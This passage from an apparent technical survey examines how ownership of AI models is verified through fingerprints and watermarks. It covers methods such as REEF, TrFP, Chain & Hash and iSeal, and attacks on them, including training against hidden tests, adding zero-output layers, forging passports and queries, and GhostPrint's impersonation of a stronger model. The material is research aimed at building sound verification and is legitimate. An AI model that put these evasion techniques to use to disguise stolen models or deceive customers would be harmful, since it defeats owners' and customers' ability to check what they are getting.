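An inspector can also run both models on the same inputs and compare their internal activity. If a disguise leaves the outputs alone and only reorders the hidden coordinates, the activity contains the same information in a different order. A method called REEF uses a measure that ignores this order. Suppose the verifier gives n prompts to each model and records the hidden states at one layer as the rows of X for one model and Y for the other. The matrices K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ then show how similar each pair of prompts looks to each model. After centring both matrices so that their rows and columns average zero, REEF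 computes

CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖),

where ⟨K, L⟩ multiplies matching entries and adds them up, and ‖K‖ is the square root of ⟨K, K⟩. A score of 1 means that the two models see the same pattern of similarities among the prompts.

Unrelated models get high scores too. Tang and colleagues found two reasons, one of which is purely statistical. With few prompts and many coordinates, each prompt resembles itself far more than any other, so the diagonals of K and L dominate the result. For two sets of unrelated random numbers with n prompts and d coordinates, the expected score is roughly d/(d + n). With 200 prompts and 8,192 coordinates this gives 0.976, which matches what they measured. A corrected formula brought the score down to 0.001.

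The second reason remains after the correction. Seven separately trained models still had corrected scores between 0.61 and 0.80 with one another, averaging 0.69. When Tang and colleagues replaced all the weights with random numbers, the average fell to 0.46, so training must account for much of the resemblance. Models that learn from similar text apparently sort prompts in similar ways. One Qwen3-1.7B model scored higher with the unrelated Qwen2.5-7B (0.685) than with its own instruction-tuned version (0.674).

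The REEF score also depends heavily on the choice of prompts. In the SELF paper's tests, the score between Llama-2-7B and seven unrelated models was 0.19 to 0.24 on factual questions but 0.59 to 0.68 on film reviews. Both sets had 200 samples, so the statistical effect alone can't explain the difference.

FNF finds groups of neurons that become active together and compares how each group's activity rises and falls across the same inputs. AttnDiff measures how a model's attention shifts when one word in a sentence is changed. It summarises each shift by its singular values, which don't depend on the order of the coordinates, and compares the two models' summaries using CKA.

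Tang and colleagues' own method, TrFP, measures how much each layer changes the hidden state. If h_l is the hidden state of a prompt's last token after l layers, and |h| is its length, TrFP records three numbers at every layer:

- ρ_l = |h_{l+1} − h_l| / |h_l|, the size of the layer's change relative to what it received;
- ρ_l − ρ_{l−1}, the difference from the previous layer;
- e_l = |h_{l+1} − h_0|, the total distance from the starting point.

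It subtracts the average over all 200 prompts, puts the three numbers on a common scale and takes the cosine similarity between the two models at matching depths. Reordering coordinates doesn't change the length of a vector, so the shuffling attacks have no effect beyond rounding. The table shows how five methods, all with a threshold of 0.5, performed on 56 models from seven families.

| Method | Average score, related models | Average score, unrelated models | Related models recognised | Unrelated models cleared |
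|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct comparison of weights | 0.91 | 0.03 | 92% | 100% |
| HuRef | 0.93 | 0.00 | 94% | 100% |
| REEF | 0.89 | 0.73 | 100% | 0% |
| AttnDiff | 0.99 | 0.75 | 100% | 29% |
| TrFP | 0.89 | 0.25 | 100% | 100% |

The fixed threshold is unfair to AttnDiff, which needed a threshold of about 0.90 to avoid false accusations in its own tests. Its average scores were 0.99 and 0.75, so a threshold between them could do much better than 0.5. REEF's problem is more serious, because its scores for related and unrelated models overlap.

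TrFP's perfect result is also weaker evidence than it appears, because the 672 comparisons of unrelated models come from only 21 pairs of model families, and models in the same family tend to give similar results. If 13% of family pairs produced false alarms, a test of 21 pairs would still show none about one time in twenty.

### Training against a hidden test

The strongest attack on TrFP assumes a host that knows the whole method except the owner's prompts. Tang and colleagues gave this host 200 substitute prompts and had it fine-tune Falcon3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B on general instructions for 1,000 steps. The training minimised

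L = L_task + λ · S,

where L_task measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text, S is the TrFP similarity to the original on the substitute prompts, and λ sets how much the host cares about hiding.

The attack was very effective on the substitute prompts, where the similarity fell quickly towards −1, the lowest possible value. But on the owner's 200 secret prompts, the similarity never dropped below the threshold of 0.5 for either model. Raising λ soon stopped making much difference on the secret prompts, while the damage to the model kept growing. On Falcon3-7B, raising λ from 5 to 10 hardly changed the owner's score but made performance much worse.

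This resembles the result for AttnDiff, where training on leaked sentence pairs barely affected new pairs. With LLMPrint, by contrast, training on home-made prompts hid five in six models. This may be because LLMPrint depends on slight preferences between pairs of words, which a little training can reverse, while TrFP reflects how much work each layer does. Changing that everywhere probably means changing how the model computes its answers.

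The test favoured the owner, though. The substitute prompts were questions about common misconceptions, while the secret ones were statements about social groups from the ToxiGen collection. ToxiGen is the paper's default source of prompts, so a host that followed Kerckhoffs's principle would train on other samples from it, and probably on several other collections. The attack also trained only a LoRA adapter. Training all the weights on a wider range of prompts would take more compute, but it might carry over better to the owner's prompts.

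### Moving the weights into a different architecture

Every method above requires choosing which layers to compare, and a host can make that difficult by changing the number of layers. Developers also do this for ordinary reasons. Upstage, for example, built SOLAR 10.7B from two copies of the 32-layer Mistral 7B. It joined layers 1–24 of the first copy to layers 9–32 of the second, then trained the resulting 48-layer model further.

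Matching the two models by relative depth, as TrFP does, would pair the wrong layers. TrFP's formula matches Mistral's 17th layer with SOLAR's 25th, which is a copy of Mistral's ninth. SELF and HuRef would do better, because SELF reads the first eight layers and HuRef the last two, and those are in the same places in both models. Upstage had no reason to hide where the weights came from, but a host that did could easily arrange the layers so that these no longer line up.

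Such a host could even add layers without changing any answers. Each layer adds its result to the hidden state it received, so a layer whose output matrices contain only zeros passes the hidden state on unchanged. If the host put eight of these layers at the front of a 32-layer model and filled their query and key matrices with random numbers, SELF would read only the random numbers. With two more such layers at the end, HuRef would also read only random numbers. Running the ten extra layers would increase the computing by nearly a third, but the host could avoid this by adding them only to the copy it gives an inspector. An inspector therefore also needs to know that the file is the one the service runs, which also matters in disputes before a judge.

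Layers full of zeros are easy to notice, and an inspector could compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other instead of matching them by position. Tang and colleagues mention GhostSpec, a method that lines up the layers of models with different depths before comparing them. A host could use very small numbers instead of zeros, which would change the model's answers slightly, but the original layers would still be in the file.

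Removing layers and neurons is harder to undo. Sheared-Llama-1.3B is Llama-2-7B pruned to less than a fifth of its parameters and then trained further. TrFP still measured a similarity of 0.89 between the two models, and AttnDiff measured 0.99. But TrFP's scores for unrelated models are much lower than AttnDiff's, so its 0.89 may be better evidence than AttnDiff's 0.99.

The most thorough way to repackage a stolen model is to train a new model on its answers, as transfer learning did with image classifiers. The new model contains none of the stolen weights, so comparing weights can't reveal the copying. The SELF paper reports small distances for three "distilled" models that DeepSeek trained on the answers of its R1 model, but these are distances to the Qwen and Llama models from which DeepSeek started the training, not to R1.

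### Can a mark be impossible to remove?

*Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and colleagues, 2024) proves that a host can't remove a certain mark from the weights without badly damaging the model, under assumptions about what the host knows. The owner makes the mark by adding a small random number δ_i to the bias of each token i, which is its entry in the vector b of the model's final step. The marked model uses some tokens slightly more often than the unmarked model would and others slightly less often, and an owner who knows the δ_i can detect this in enough text.

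In a simplified version of the argument, suppose there are n tokens and each δ_i has a typical size of ε. The owner multiplies each token's total shift from its original bias by δ_i and adds up the results, which gives about nε² for the marked model. The host knows neither the original biases nor the δ_i, so any further change v it makes is unrelated to the mark and changes the owner's sum by a random amount, typically of size ε|v|, where |v| is the length of v. To have a fair chance of cancelling nε², the host needs |v| to be about nε. The owner's change had a length of only about ε√n, so the host has to move the biases √n times as far, which is about 224 times for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

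This proof that removing the mark seriously harms the model's quality depends on two assumptions. The first is that the host knows nothing about the original biases beyond what the marked model reveals. The second is that quality depends on how far the biases are from the originals, so that a change 224 times as long as the mark does far more harm than the mark did. Random changes to the weights fit these assumptions well. In the experiments on OPT models, such changes had to lower a quality score to 0 out of 100 before the detection rate fell to 50%.

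Fine-tuning does not fit them, because ordinary text tells the host how often each token should appear. When a host trains the biases on such text, the slope of the loss for token i is

∂L/∂b_i = (how often the model predicts token i) − (how often token i occurs).

Training lowers a token's bias if the mark makes the model use that token too often, and raises it if the mark makes the token too rare. Training therefore moves the biases in almost exactly the direction that removes the mark, even if the host doesn't know there is one. A bias that is 0.2 too high makes an uncommon token about 22% too frequent, and the host can detect an excess of that size once the token has appeared a few hundred times. Common tokens quickly appear that often, and they also supply most of the owner's evidence.

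If the host's text comes from different sources than the owner's training data, fine-tuning will replace the original token frequencies with new ones. This still erases the mark, and customers may not mind if the new text suits their needs. The first assumption also fails for model families, such as Llama, that have no biases in the final step. A host that found biases there would know they had been added and could delete them.

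## Claiming or imitating another model's identity

A host that can't remove the owner's fingerprint may be able to produce a second one, so that the model seems to have two owners. This is called an ambiguity attack. The owner's evidence remains valid, but it can't settle the dispute unless a judge can tell which claim is genuine.

| Forgery | Who lies | About which model | What the liar wants the test to show |
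|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity attack | The host | The stolen model | The host made it |
| False claim | An accuser | An independent model | Its developer copied the accuser's model |
| Impersonation | The host | A cheap model | It is the expensive model that customers pay for |

### Forging a second fingerprint

Fan, Ng and Chan (2019), in *Rethinking Deep Neural Network Ownership Verification*, forged fingerprints for marked image classifiers without changing a single weight. In one of the schemes they attacked, the owner hides a string of 256 bits in the weights w and reads it with a secret matrix X:

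y_j = σ(Σ_i X_ji w_i),

where σ squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1, and bit j is 1 if y_j is above one half. The owner fixes X and trains the weights until the right bits appear. A forger fixes the weights, picks any bits and adjusts X instead. With the two weights 0.2 and −0.1, for example, the row (1, −1) gives a sum of 0.3 and so a 1, while the row (−1, 1) gives a 0.

Forging the matrix took 50 seconds, or 2.5% of the time needed to train the classifier. The ownership test then recovered every forged bit, even after Fan and colleagues had retrained the classifier for a different task. The numbers in the forged matrix were also hard to tell from those in the real one.

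Fan and colleagues forged trigger sets for the scheme of Adi and colleagues in a similar way. The forger picks some images, gives each a random label, and adds faint noise, adjusting it until the classifier returns those labels. This took 100 seconds and again succeeded on every image. After the classifier was retrained on CIFAR-100, 27.8% of the forged triggers still worked, against 25.0% of the real ones, so a judge can't identify the real set by checking which survives better.

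The forger needs no training data. Fan and colleagues explain that if a model's accuracy doesn't depend on the fingerprint, anyone can search for new fingerprints without affecting accuracy. A fingerprint forged this way also works on the owner's original model, whereas one the host trained into its own copy would not.

### Passports and how to replace them

Fan and colleagues' defence makes accuracy depend on the fingerprint. Many image classifiers multiply each channel of a layer by a scale factor γ and add a bias β. Normally the classifier stores these numbers. In their scheme, it calculates them from a secret input called a passport:

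γ = average(W ∗ s_γ), β = average(W ∗ s_β),

where s_γ and s_β make up the passport and ∗ applies the filters W of the preceding layer to it. The owner trains the classifier to work with these factors and makes the signs of the γ values spell out a signature. A judge checks the signs and also checks that the classifier is accurate with the passport. A forged passport should give the wrong factors and ruin its accuracy.

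Chen, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Ambiguity Attack Against Passport-based DNN Intellectual Property Protection Schemes*, found other factors that work in place of those derived from the passport. Their attacker has the weights but not the passport, and can tell which layers need one because their factors are missing. The attacker puts ordinary normalisation layers there, starts every γ at 1 and every β at 0, and trains only these values, leaving the rest of the classifier unchanged.

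Scale factors rarely change sign during training, so the attacker might not move them far enough from their starting values. Chen and colleagues therefore passed the factors through a small extra network, which made sign changes easier. With less than 10% of the training data, the classifier came within 2% of its original accuracy.

They had already shown that many sets of factors can work. They took a classifier with 64 scale factors and 94.7% accuracy, started from different signs, and retrained on all the data. Accuracy stayed close to 94.7%, although only about 60% of the signs matched the owner's (chance would give 50%). Passports therefore stop a forger who has no data, but not one who has a modest amount. For CIFAR-10, 10% of the training data is 5,000 images, about as many as Lukas and colleagues needed to remove a watermark.

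### Settling rival claims by date

A commitment offers a simpler defence. The owner calculates

c = Hash(name, model, queries, answers, r),

where r is a random number that prevents anyone from checking guesses about the contents. The owner publishes c on a public board that records the date. In a dispute the owner reveals the contents to the judge, who recalculates the hash. Changing one query would give a different hash.

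| Date | Owner | Host |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Finishes the model and publishes a commitment to it and 100 queries | – |
| 1 June | Releases the model | Copies it |
| 3 June | – | Forges 100 queries and publishes a commitment |
| 1 September | Reveals the March commitment | Reveals the June commitment |

Both sets of queries pass the test in September, but the owner committed to its set earlier. The host could not have committed to its own before June, because it needed the weights to forge the queries.

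If the owner never registered anything, both sets would still pass, but only the host's would have a date. Registering in September would only show that the owner registered after the host. The date also protects the owner only if nobody else had the weights before the owner registered. An employee who copied them on the last day of training could register before the company did.

An owner without a commitment has to rely on other evidence, such as training records. In proof-of-learning, the owner keeps intermediate versions of the model and the data used between them, so that a judge can repeat parts of the training. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) points out that this method helps only if the suspect model is identical to the owner's. Other researchers have found ways to fake such records with less work than training takes. In 2023, Liu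 and colleagues knew of no model with a timestamped commitment.

### Accusing an innocent developer

A commitment shows when somebody chose the queries but not whether they chose them honestly. Liu and colleagues studied an accuser who prepares queries that will match models nobody has trained yet. Their judge accepts a claim only if it passes four checks:

1. The accuser's own model gives the claimed answers to more than a share T of the queries.
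2. The suspect model does too.
3. The queries, answers and model match the commitment.
4. The accuser's commitment is older than the suspect's, if the suspect has one.

The accuser passes all four with adversarial examples, images with small changes that make a classifier give a wrong answer. Classifiers trained separately on similar data often make the same mistakes, so an image that fools one may well fool another. To make this more likely, the accuser trains several classifiers and looks for changes that fool all of them. For an image x̂ with true label y, it maximises

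L(F_A(x̂), y) + (1/n) Σ L(F_k(x̂), y),

where L measures how wrong a classifier's answer is, F_A is the accuser's model and F_1 to F_n are the others. The accuser may change each pixel by up to 16 brightness levels. It records the resulting wrong labels as its secret answers, publishes a commitment and waits for somebody to train a similar model.

Some schemes fix the wrong label in advance. The accuser then has to push every classifier towards that particular label, which is harder.

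For CIFAR-10, the accuser trained ten extra classifiers at 18 minutes each and spent 14 minutes on the images, a little over three hours in total. The accuser doesn't need a good model either, since a classifier with 75% accuracy was enough to claim one with 86.3% accuracy under the mixed threshold described below.

### Where to set the threshold

Liu and colleagues compared three ways for a judge to set T. The judge trains a model, makes queries for it honestly, and measures how often other models match:

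- The independent threshold is the highest match rate among independent models.
- The extracted threshold is the lowest match rate among models derived from the judge's model.
- The mixed threshold is the average over both groups.

The table shows these thresholds for six schemes on CIFAR-10. Its last column shows how well an innocent classifier, with a different architecture and training images, matched the dishonest accuser's queries.

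| Scheme | Independent | Mixed | Extracted | Innocent classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adi and colleagues' triggers | 10% | 29% | 48% | 94% |
| EWE, which ties triggers to features of ordinary images | 2% | 33% | 64% | 69% |
| Blind watermark, which hides the mark in ordinary-looking images | 23% | 62% | 100% | 94% |
| DAWN, which gives API customers a few wrong labels to catch copying | 1% | 39% | 76% | 69% |
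| Conferrable examples, meant to fool only derived models | 28% | 58% | 87% | 94% |
| Dataset inference, which looks for traces of the owner's training data | 90% | 81% | 73% | 100% |

The figures for dataset inference are scaled effect sizes, not match rates. This test has a problem even when nobody cheats, because an independent classifier trained on similar images scored higher than a derived one.

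A low threshold catches more thieves but makes false accusations easier. With Adi and colleagues' triggers, a host whose model originally matches all 100 would have to spoil 90 answers to escape at the lower, independent threshold, but only 52 at the extracted one. Even the extracted threshold wrongly flagged the innocent classifier. That classifier matched nearly twice as many triggers as the least similar derived model, so no threshold could catch the derived model without also flagging the innocent one.

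In the setting shown in the table, only the blind watermark and DAWN rejected the false claim at the extracted threshold. The blind watermark rejected it because its threshold was 100%, but a threshold that high would also let a real thief escape by changing one answer.

Liu and colleagues also tested Amazon's Rekognition, a commercial service that recognises facial features. They trained their own model on a public collection of celebrity photographs and knew nothing about Amazon's model or data. Rekognition gave the planned wrong answer to about 68% of the images under five of the schemes, and scored 99.9% under the sixth, dataset inference. All six results were above even the extracted thresholds. The task had only two possible answers, so every mistake counted as a match.

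These attacks assume that the accuser has data similar to the suspect's training data. A model trained on rare or private data may therefore be harder to claim falsely.

### How a weak test helps a guilty host

The possibility of false claims also makes an honest owner's evidence less convincing. A guilty host could take a model that everyone agrees is unrelated, make adversarial queries for it in an afternoon, and show the judge that the same test assigns that model to the wrong owner.

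The possibility that other accusers cheat can greatly weaken an owner's evidence. Suppose an honest test matches 99% of derived models and one in a thousand independent models. A match is then 990 times as likely if the host is guilty as if it's innocent. But if one in twenty accusers of innocent hosts makes dishonest queries that always produce a match, an innocent host will match about 5.1% of the time, and a match will be only about 19 times as likely if the host is guilty.

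The owner therefore has to show that they chose their queries honestly. The judge can check this by trying the queries on several unrelated models and rejecting the claim if those match too. Liu and colleagues warn that an accuser who brings many disputes could learn how the judge's models behave and design queries that those models won't match. They suggest limiting the number of disputes or making them expensive.

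This check also depends on timestamps. If the accuser can choose queries after seeing the suspect model, they can search for mistakes that only that model makes, and testing the queries on the judge's models will reveal nothing unusual.

The judge could choose the queries instead. With an embedded fingerprint, the judge would have to be involved before every release, even though most models never end up in a dispute. With an intrinsic fingerprint, the judge can wait until a dispute begins, provided the owner has registered the model.

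A developer can also train a model to resist adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the false match rate from 94.3% to 32.5%, which is still above the mixed threshold of 29% for Adi and colleagues' triggers. It also lowered accuracy from 86.3% to 83.1%, and such training takes 3 to 30 times as long.

### Requiring a particular signature

Some intrinsic fingerprints compare two models' answers directly, and an accuser can fool these with unusually easy images instead of misleading ones. Shao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *FIT-Print*, made unrelated models look alike by altering photographs so that all the models would classify them correctly and with high confidence. Under a method called ModelDiff, the distance between unrelated dog classifiers fell from 0.131 to 0.093, below the average of 0.108 for models derived from the accuser's. Distances under another method, Zest, also fell,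 but stayed 20% and 36% above the averages for derived models.

FIT-Print requires the models to produce a chosen signature instead of merely similar answers. The owner picks a pattern of 256 bits, such as a small logo, and adjusts a set of images until their model produces it. In the version called FIT-ModelDiff, each bit depends on how much altering an image changes the model's output:

bit_i = sign(cos(M(x_i + r_i), M(x_i)) − 0.924),

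where M(x_i) is the model's list of class probabilities for the original image, r_i is the alteration, and cos measures how similar the two lists are. If the lists are very similar the bit is +1, otherwise it is −1. A suspect model may get up to 80 of the 256 bits wrong. If each bit were a coin toss, an unrelated model would do that well less than once in a billion tests.

FIT-Print recognised all 48 derived models and gave no false alarms in 144 comparisons with unrelated ones. Older methods, except one that reads the weights, gave false alarms in 4% to 40% of the same comparisons. Shao and colleagues also simulated an accuser who adjusted the images on several unrelated models at once, and this hardly improved the accuser's matches. But the 144 comparisons used models derived from only four originals, and there is no proof that false claims are impossible.

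If the accuser doesn't alter an image, the two lists in FIT-ModelDiff's formula are identical and the result is +1 for every model. An accuser who registers a pattern with at least 176 positive bits can therefore claim every model without any search. A judge can prevent this by requiring equal numbers of positive and negative bits. The accuser would then match 128 bits with unaltered images and need another 48, which it might get using adversarial examples that change many models' answers. The simulated accuser did not try either shortcut.

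Like iSeal, FIT-Print also needs a trusted body to register models, images and signatures. Shao and colleagues suggest that patent offices or AI regulators could do this, but no such registry exists yet. They don't know whether FIT-Print works for image generators that rely on random numbers.

### Letting a hash choose the answers

Chain & Hash prevents an accuser from choosing the answers. With Q for the set of questions and R for the list of 256 possible responses, the owner calculates

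H_i = Hash(q_i, Q, R)

for each question q_i. The last byte of H_i is a number from 0 to 255, which selects the response. Because each hash covers the whole set, changing one letter of one question gives every question a new response.

Russinovich and colleagues calculate that the chance of guessing the responses to all k questions is (1/256)^k, about one in 10²⁴ for ten questions. But their test requires only two matches in ten, and an accuser can try as many question sets as it likes. It can ask an existing model ten questions and put the ten answers into its list of responses. It can then make trivial changes to the questions, such as adding a comma, and recalculate the hashes until they assign two of the questions the answers the model already gives.

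If the changes don't affect the model's answers, each attempt succeeds with probability

P(at least 2 matches in 10) = 1 − (255/256)¹⁰ − 10 · (1/256) · (255/256)⁹ ≈ 0.00067.

The accuser should succeed after about 1,500 attempts, which take a computer a fraction of a second. Requiring five matches would raise this to about 4 billion attempts, which a graphics processor could still do quickly. Requiring eight would raise it to about 4 × 10¹⁷. A higher threshold would also make it easier for a guilty host to escape detection by suppressing a few answers.

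An accuser who committed to the test questions before the suspect model existed could not tailor them to that model's behavior. The judge could then ask unrelated models the same questions to check whether many models answer them alike.

The hash also doesn't prevent a host from fine-tuning a stolen model to add its own Chain & Hash fingerprint. Checking the earliest public version for fingerprints settles the resulting ownership dispute only if the real owner released that version. If the model was private before it leaked, the earliest public version may be the host's, so the real owner needs a commitment too.

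### Passing a weak model off as a strong one

In impersonation, the host wants its model to match another model, which reverses the usual situation. A customer pays for a strong model, but the host runs a smaller one to save money. The customer sends test questions to check which model the service runs. Zhang, Li and Wang (2026), in *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"*, propose an attack called GhostPrint that trains the smaller model to pass this check.

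Their host knows how the test works and what kind of questions it uses, but not the exact questions. It can also collect the strong model's answers. The training has two parts:

1. The host trains a LoRA adapter on the strong model's answers to similar questions.
2. It has the small model write several answers to each question, uses its own imitation of the test to choose the one that looks most like the strong model's, and trains on those.

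A small adapter can't make a weak model behave like a strong one in general, but it may be enough for a narrow set of questions. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a single weight matrix. Let R be the difference between the strong and weak models' matrices, and let λ₁, λ₂, … be the amounts by which the questions vary in different directions, from largest to smallest. The best adapter of rank r then has an average squared error of at most

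‖R‖² · (λ_{r+1} + λ_{r+2} + …),

where ‖R‖ measures the size of the difference. If the questions vary in no more than r directions, the sum is zero and the adapter can imitate the matrix perfectly on them. A real model has many matrices with other calculations between them, so this explains why the attack might work but doesn't predict how well.

The table shows how often each service passed as the strong model under three tests, in the order described here. LLMmap sends a model questions meant to reveal its identity, then matches it to one of 52 models. LLM-idio classifies answers to ordinary questions by their style. Model Equality Testing (MET) compares a sample of answers with a sample from the genuine model.

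| Models | Weak model, unchanged | Best adapter for each test | One combined model | Genuine strong model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B posing as 7B | 12%, 7%, 7% | 95%, 59%, 23% | 86%, 55%, 17% | 92%, 99%, 100% |
| Qwen2 1.5B posing as 7B | 4%, 7%, 33% | 76%, 71%, 40% | 81%, 58%, 27% | 81%, 99%, 97% |
| Phi-3 mini posing as medium | 6%, 29%, 43% | 80%, 64%, 60% | 77%, 51%, 53% | 91%, 77%, 97% |

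The combined model, which uses several adapters and chooses between them for each input, is the fairest guide to how well the attack works, because a host normally doesn't know which test a customer will use. Some of the best adapters did well on only one test. The Gemma adapter that passed LLMmap 95% of the time passed LLM-idio only 31% of the time, and the Phi-3 adapter that passed MET 60% of the time never passed LLMmap. For Qwen2, though, a single adapter had the best results on both LLMmap and LLM-idio and came close to the best on MET.

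GhostPrint clearly defeated LLMmap within a model family, but imitation may defeat the other tests only when the customer collects few answers. The LLM-idio figures come from single answers. If a customer required at least 18 of 20 answers to look genuine, and the answers were independent, the real Gemma 7B would pass 99.8% of the time and the combined imitation about once in 1,100 tries.

The MET results used ten answers to one question, a tenth of the test's usual sample, which is why the unchanged Phi-3 mini passed 43% of the time. With 1,000 answers, MET rejected every adapter. Zhang and colleagues consider that many answers too expensive for frequent checks, but a customer with a large contract might pay for them once.

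Imitating a model from a different family was harder under LLMmap. Gemma 2B never passed as Qwen2-7B, and Qwen2-1.5B passed as Gemma 7B only 6% of the time. Both passed LLM-idio more than 95% of the time, so that test seems to depend on stylistic features that a small model can easily learn.

The customer could also check whether the service performs as well as the strong model. After training, Gemma 2B solved 9% of a school mathematics benchmark, while Gemma 7B solved 50%, so twenty problems would usually expose the difference. The test would work less well for Phi-3, where the scores were 78% and 86%. A host could recognise benchmark questions and send them to the genuine model, so the customer would do better to write new ones.

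### Removing and forging the source of an image

Image generators also leave traces in their pictures, which investigators use to identify the generator. Yao and Juarez (2026), in *Smudged Fingerprints*, tested 14 methods for doing this on pictures of faces from 12 generators. Their attacker makes imperceptible changes to the finished picture, not to the generator. A removal attack succeeds if the method attributes the picture to any other generator, while a forgery attack has to get it attributed to the one the attacker chose.

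The table gives success rates for four of the methods. An outsider knows the 12 candidate generators and trains its own classifier to practise attacks on, while an insider has access to the whole identification system.

| Features the method uses | Accuracy without attack | Removal, outsider | Forgery, outsider | Removal, insider | Forgery, insider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features learned by a neural network | 98% | 78% | 6% | 100% | Nearly 100% |
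| Statistics of image frequencies | 95% | 93% | 14% | 100% | 99% |
| How quickly high frequencies fade | 79% | Nearly 100% | 26% | 99% | 26% |
| Noise left after smoothing the picture | 67% | 10% | Under 1% | 100% | 98% |

Forgery was harder than removal against every method. Yao and Juarez explain that the remover can push a picture towards whichever wrong answer is nearest, while the forger has to reach a specific one. The two tasks would be the same if there were only two candidates.

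Some of the outsiders' forgeries may have been accidents. There are 11 wrong generators, so an attacker who removes 78% of the traces and leaves the new answer to chance would get the chosen generator about 7% of the time. The 6% in the first row is no better than chance. The 26% for fading frequencies is nearly three times what chance would give, so those attackers were steering the result.

An insider could forge almost any source under three of these four methods. Keeping the identification system secret is therefore very important, but an investigator who has to defend a result in court may not be able to keep it secret.

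## Proving ownership to a judge more than once

An ownership dispute usually reveals the owner's secret queries. The host and its associates can then block those queries or train the model to stop giving the identifying responses, so the owner needs new queries for the next claim. Closing the hearing to the public helps little, because the host's logs already contain the queries.

### A budget of fingerprints

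Suppose an owner plants N fingerprints and uses k of them in each dispute. If revealing one fingerprint doesn't endanger the others, the owner can bring N/k claims. With N = 128 and k = 16, that is eight claims.

The budget shrinks if training a model to stop giving the revealed answers also damages secret ones. The table shows a case where hosts share everything they learn and each round of training erases a quarter of the secret fingerprints that still work. For each proof, the owner sends 16 unused queries and needs five matches.

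| Dispute | Unused fingerprints beforehand | Expected matches out of 16 | Chance of at least five matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128 | 16 | 100% |
| 2 | 112 | 12 | Nearly 100% |
| 4 | 80 | 6.8 | 87% |
| 5 | 64 | 5.1 | 61% |
| 6 | 48 | 3.8 | 32% |
| 8 | 16 | 2.1 | 5% |

On these assumptions the owner can expect to make about four claims. Each claim uses up more fingerprints if the host also suppresses answers. An owner needed about 128 queries for a good chance of success against the attack that spoiled 95% of Chain & Hash answers, so 128 fingerprints would be enough for one dispute. The 24,576 Perinucleus fingerprints that Nasery, Hayase and colleagues planted in one model would be enough for 192. A Chain & Hash claim also reveals the whole question set, even if the judge asks only ten of the questions, so the owner needs a separate set for every dispute.

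Schemes differ in how much damage spreads to the secret fingerprints. Wu and colleagues tested this by leaking half of their multiple-choice fingerprints to an attacker, who trained a LoRA adapter on the leaked questions mixed with ordinary ones. With enough training, the leaked fingerprints stopped working completely. The secret ones held up better when the owner had split each searched string into more pieces.

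Fingerprints of this kind also aren't limited to a fixed set of queries, because the owner, or a judge who wants to prevent false claims, can search the original model for new ones after each dispute. The grey-box attack on LLMPrint showed that new queries still fail if the host has trained its copy on good imitations of them.

### iSeal and its four parties

In *iSeal*, Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried to make a fingerprint that still works after disclosure. They train the model to decode messages written in a secret code, rather than planting a list of unrelated answers. A host who sees one message and its decoded text should then learn little about the next.

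| Party | What it has | What iSeal assumes about it |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | The original model, the encoder that writes the code and the training texts | It may want to claim too much, so it doesn't choose the key or the texts |
| Thief | The stolen weights, control of the service, and any queries and answers from earlier disputes | It is dishonest and may work with others, but doesn't have the encoder |
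| Judge | The encoder, the texts and API access to both models | It is trustworthy |
| Registration authority | The key, the encoder and the texts | It is trustworthy |

The scheme works as follows:

1. The authority draws a random key of 32 hexadecimal digits (0–9 and a–f) and picks a set of texts, such as news reports.
2. A keyed hash turns the key into one seed per layer of a small neural network, the encoder E. The seeds determine the encoder's weights, which never change afterwards.
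3. The encoder turns each text x into a hexadecimal string E(x). The owner trains the model to answer this string with x, written in an error-correcting code.
4. In a dispute, the judge encodes one of the texts, sends the string to the suspect service, corrects errors in the reply and compares the result with x.
5. For the next dispute, the judge picks a different text.

The judge accepts the claim if

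BLEU(D(M(E(x))), x) > α,

where M is the suspect model, D corrects the errors and α is the threshold. BLEU is a score that measures how many words and short phrases two texts share, so the reply doesn't have to match exactly.

### Repairing an altered reply

iSeal's error correction uses a Reed–Solomon code, which adds redundant symbols to a message. Suppose the message is the pair (2, 3). The code treats it as the line 2 + 3X and writes down the line's height at X = 0, 1, 2 and 3, which gives 2, 5, 8, 11. If the host changes the 8 to a 9, three of the four points still lie on the original line, and no other line passes through three of them. The judge can therefore recover (2, 3). In general, a code that turns n symbols into N can correct up to (N − n)/2 wrong ones, rounded down.

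Deletions are harder to correct. If the host removes the first number, the judge receives 5, 8, 11, which fits the line 5 + 3X exactly and decodes to the wrong message. Xiong and colleagues say their proof covers insertions and deletions, but it holds only if a limited number of positions differ, and one deletion can shift every position after it. The proof also doesn't apply if the host replaces the whole reply.

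The threshold α is the point where two bell curves cross, one fitted to the unmarked model's scores and the other to the marked model's. This choice treats a false accusation as no worse than a missed theft, but a court should want far fewer false accusations. Raising α would probably cause the owner to miss few additional thefts, since the two groups of scores were far apart in the experiments.

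*SEAL* (2025) recovers a registered string of bits from the model's hidden states or token scores. In a legal dispute it requires every bit to match, so a host can escape by flipping one. This rule is stricter than it needs to be. With 128 random bits, the chance that an unrelated model gets ten or fewer wrong is less than 1 in 10²⁴, so a judge could safely accept up to ten errors.

### Results on 12 models

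Xiong and colleagues report that iSeal succeeded every time on 12 models, of which they name 11, with up to 13 billion parameters. They ran the main attacks on smaller groups:

- Unlearning: the attacker obtained one query and its answer and used three methods to make the model forget them. Across four models and five repetitions, the success rate fell only from 100% to 99.8%.
- Altered replies: the attacker deleted, added or replaced words, paraphrased the reply, pasted it into other text or swapped letters for lookalikes. iSeal resisted these changes, while two older schemes often failed.
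- Further training: all the fingerprints survived fine-tuning on 52,000 general instructions, and also on 10,000 random hexadecimal strings.
- Guessing: random strings, and strings from an encoder with a wrong key, never triggered the fingerprint, even when the key was wrong in only one place.

The unlearning test is the most relevant to repeated claims, but it was mild, because a host that has been through several disputes, or one dispute with many queries, has more than one pair to train on. In the test by Wu and colleagues, the attacker had half of all the fingerprints.

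Planting the fingerprint lowered scores on a set of language-understanding tasks by one to three percentage points on three models, but by nine on Mistral-7B, from 64% to 55%. The drop on Mistral-7B, to a normalized utility of 86%, is larger than most attacks cause.

### Can the host spot the queries?

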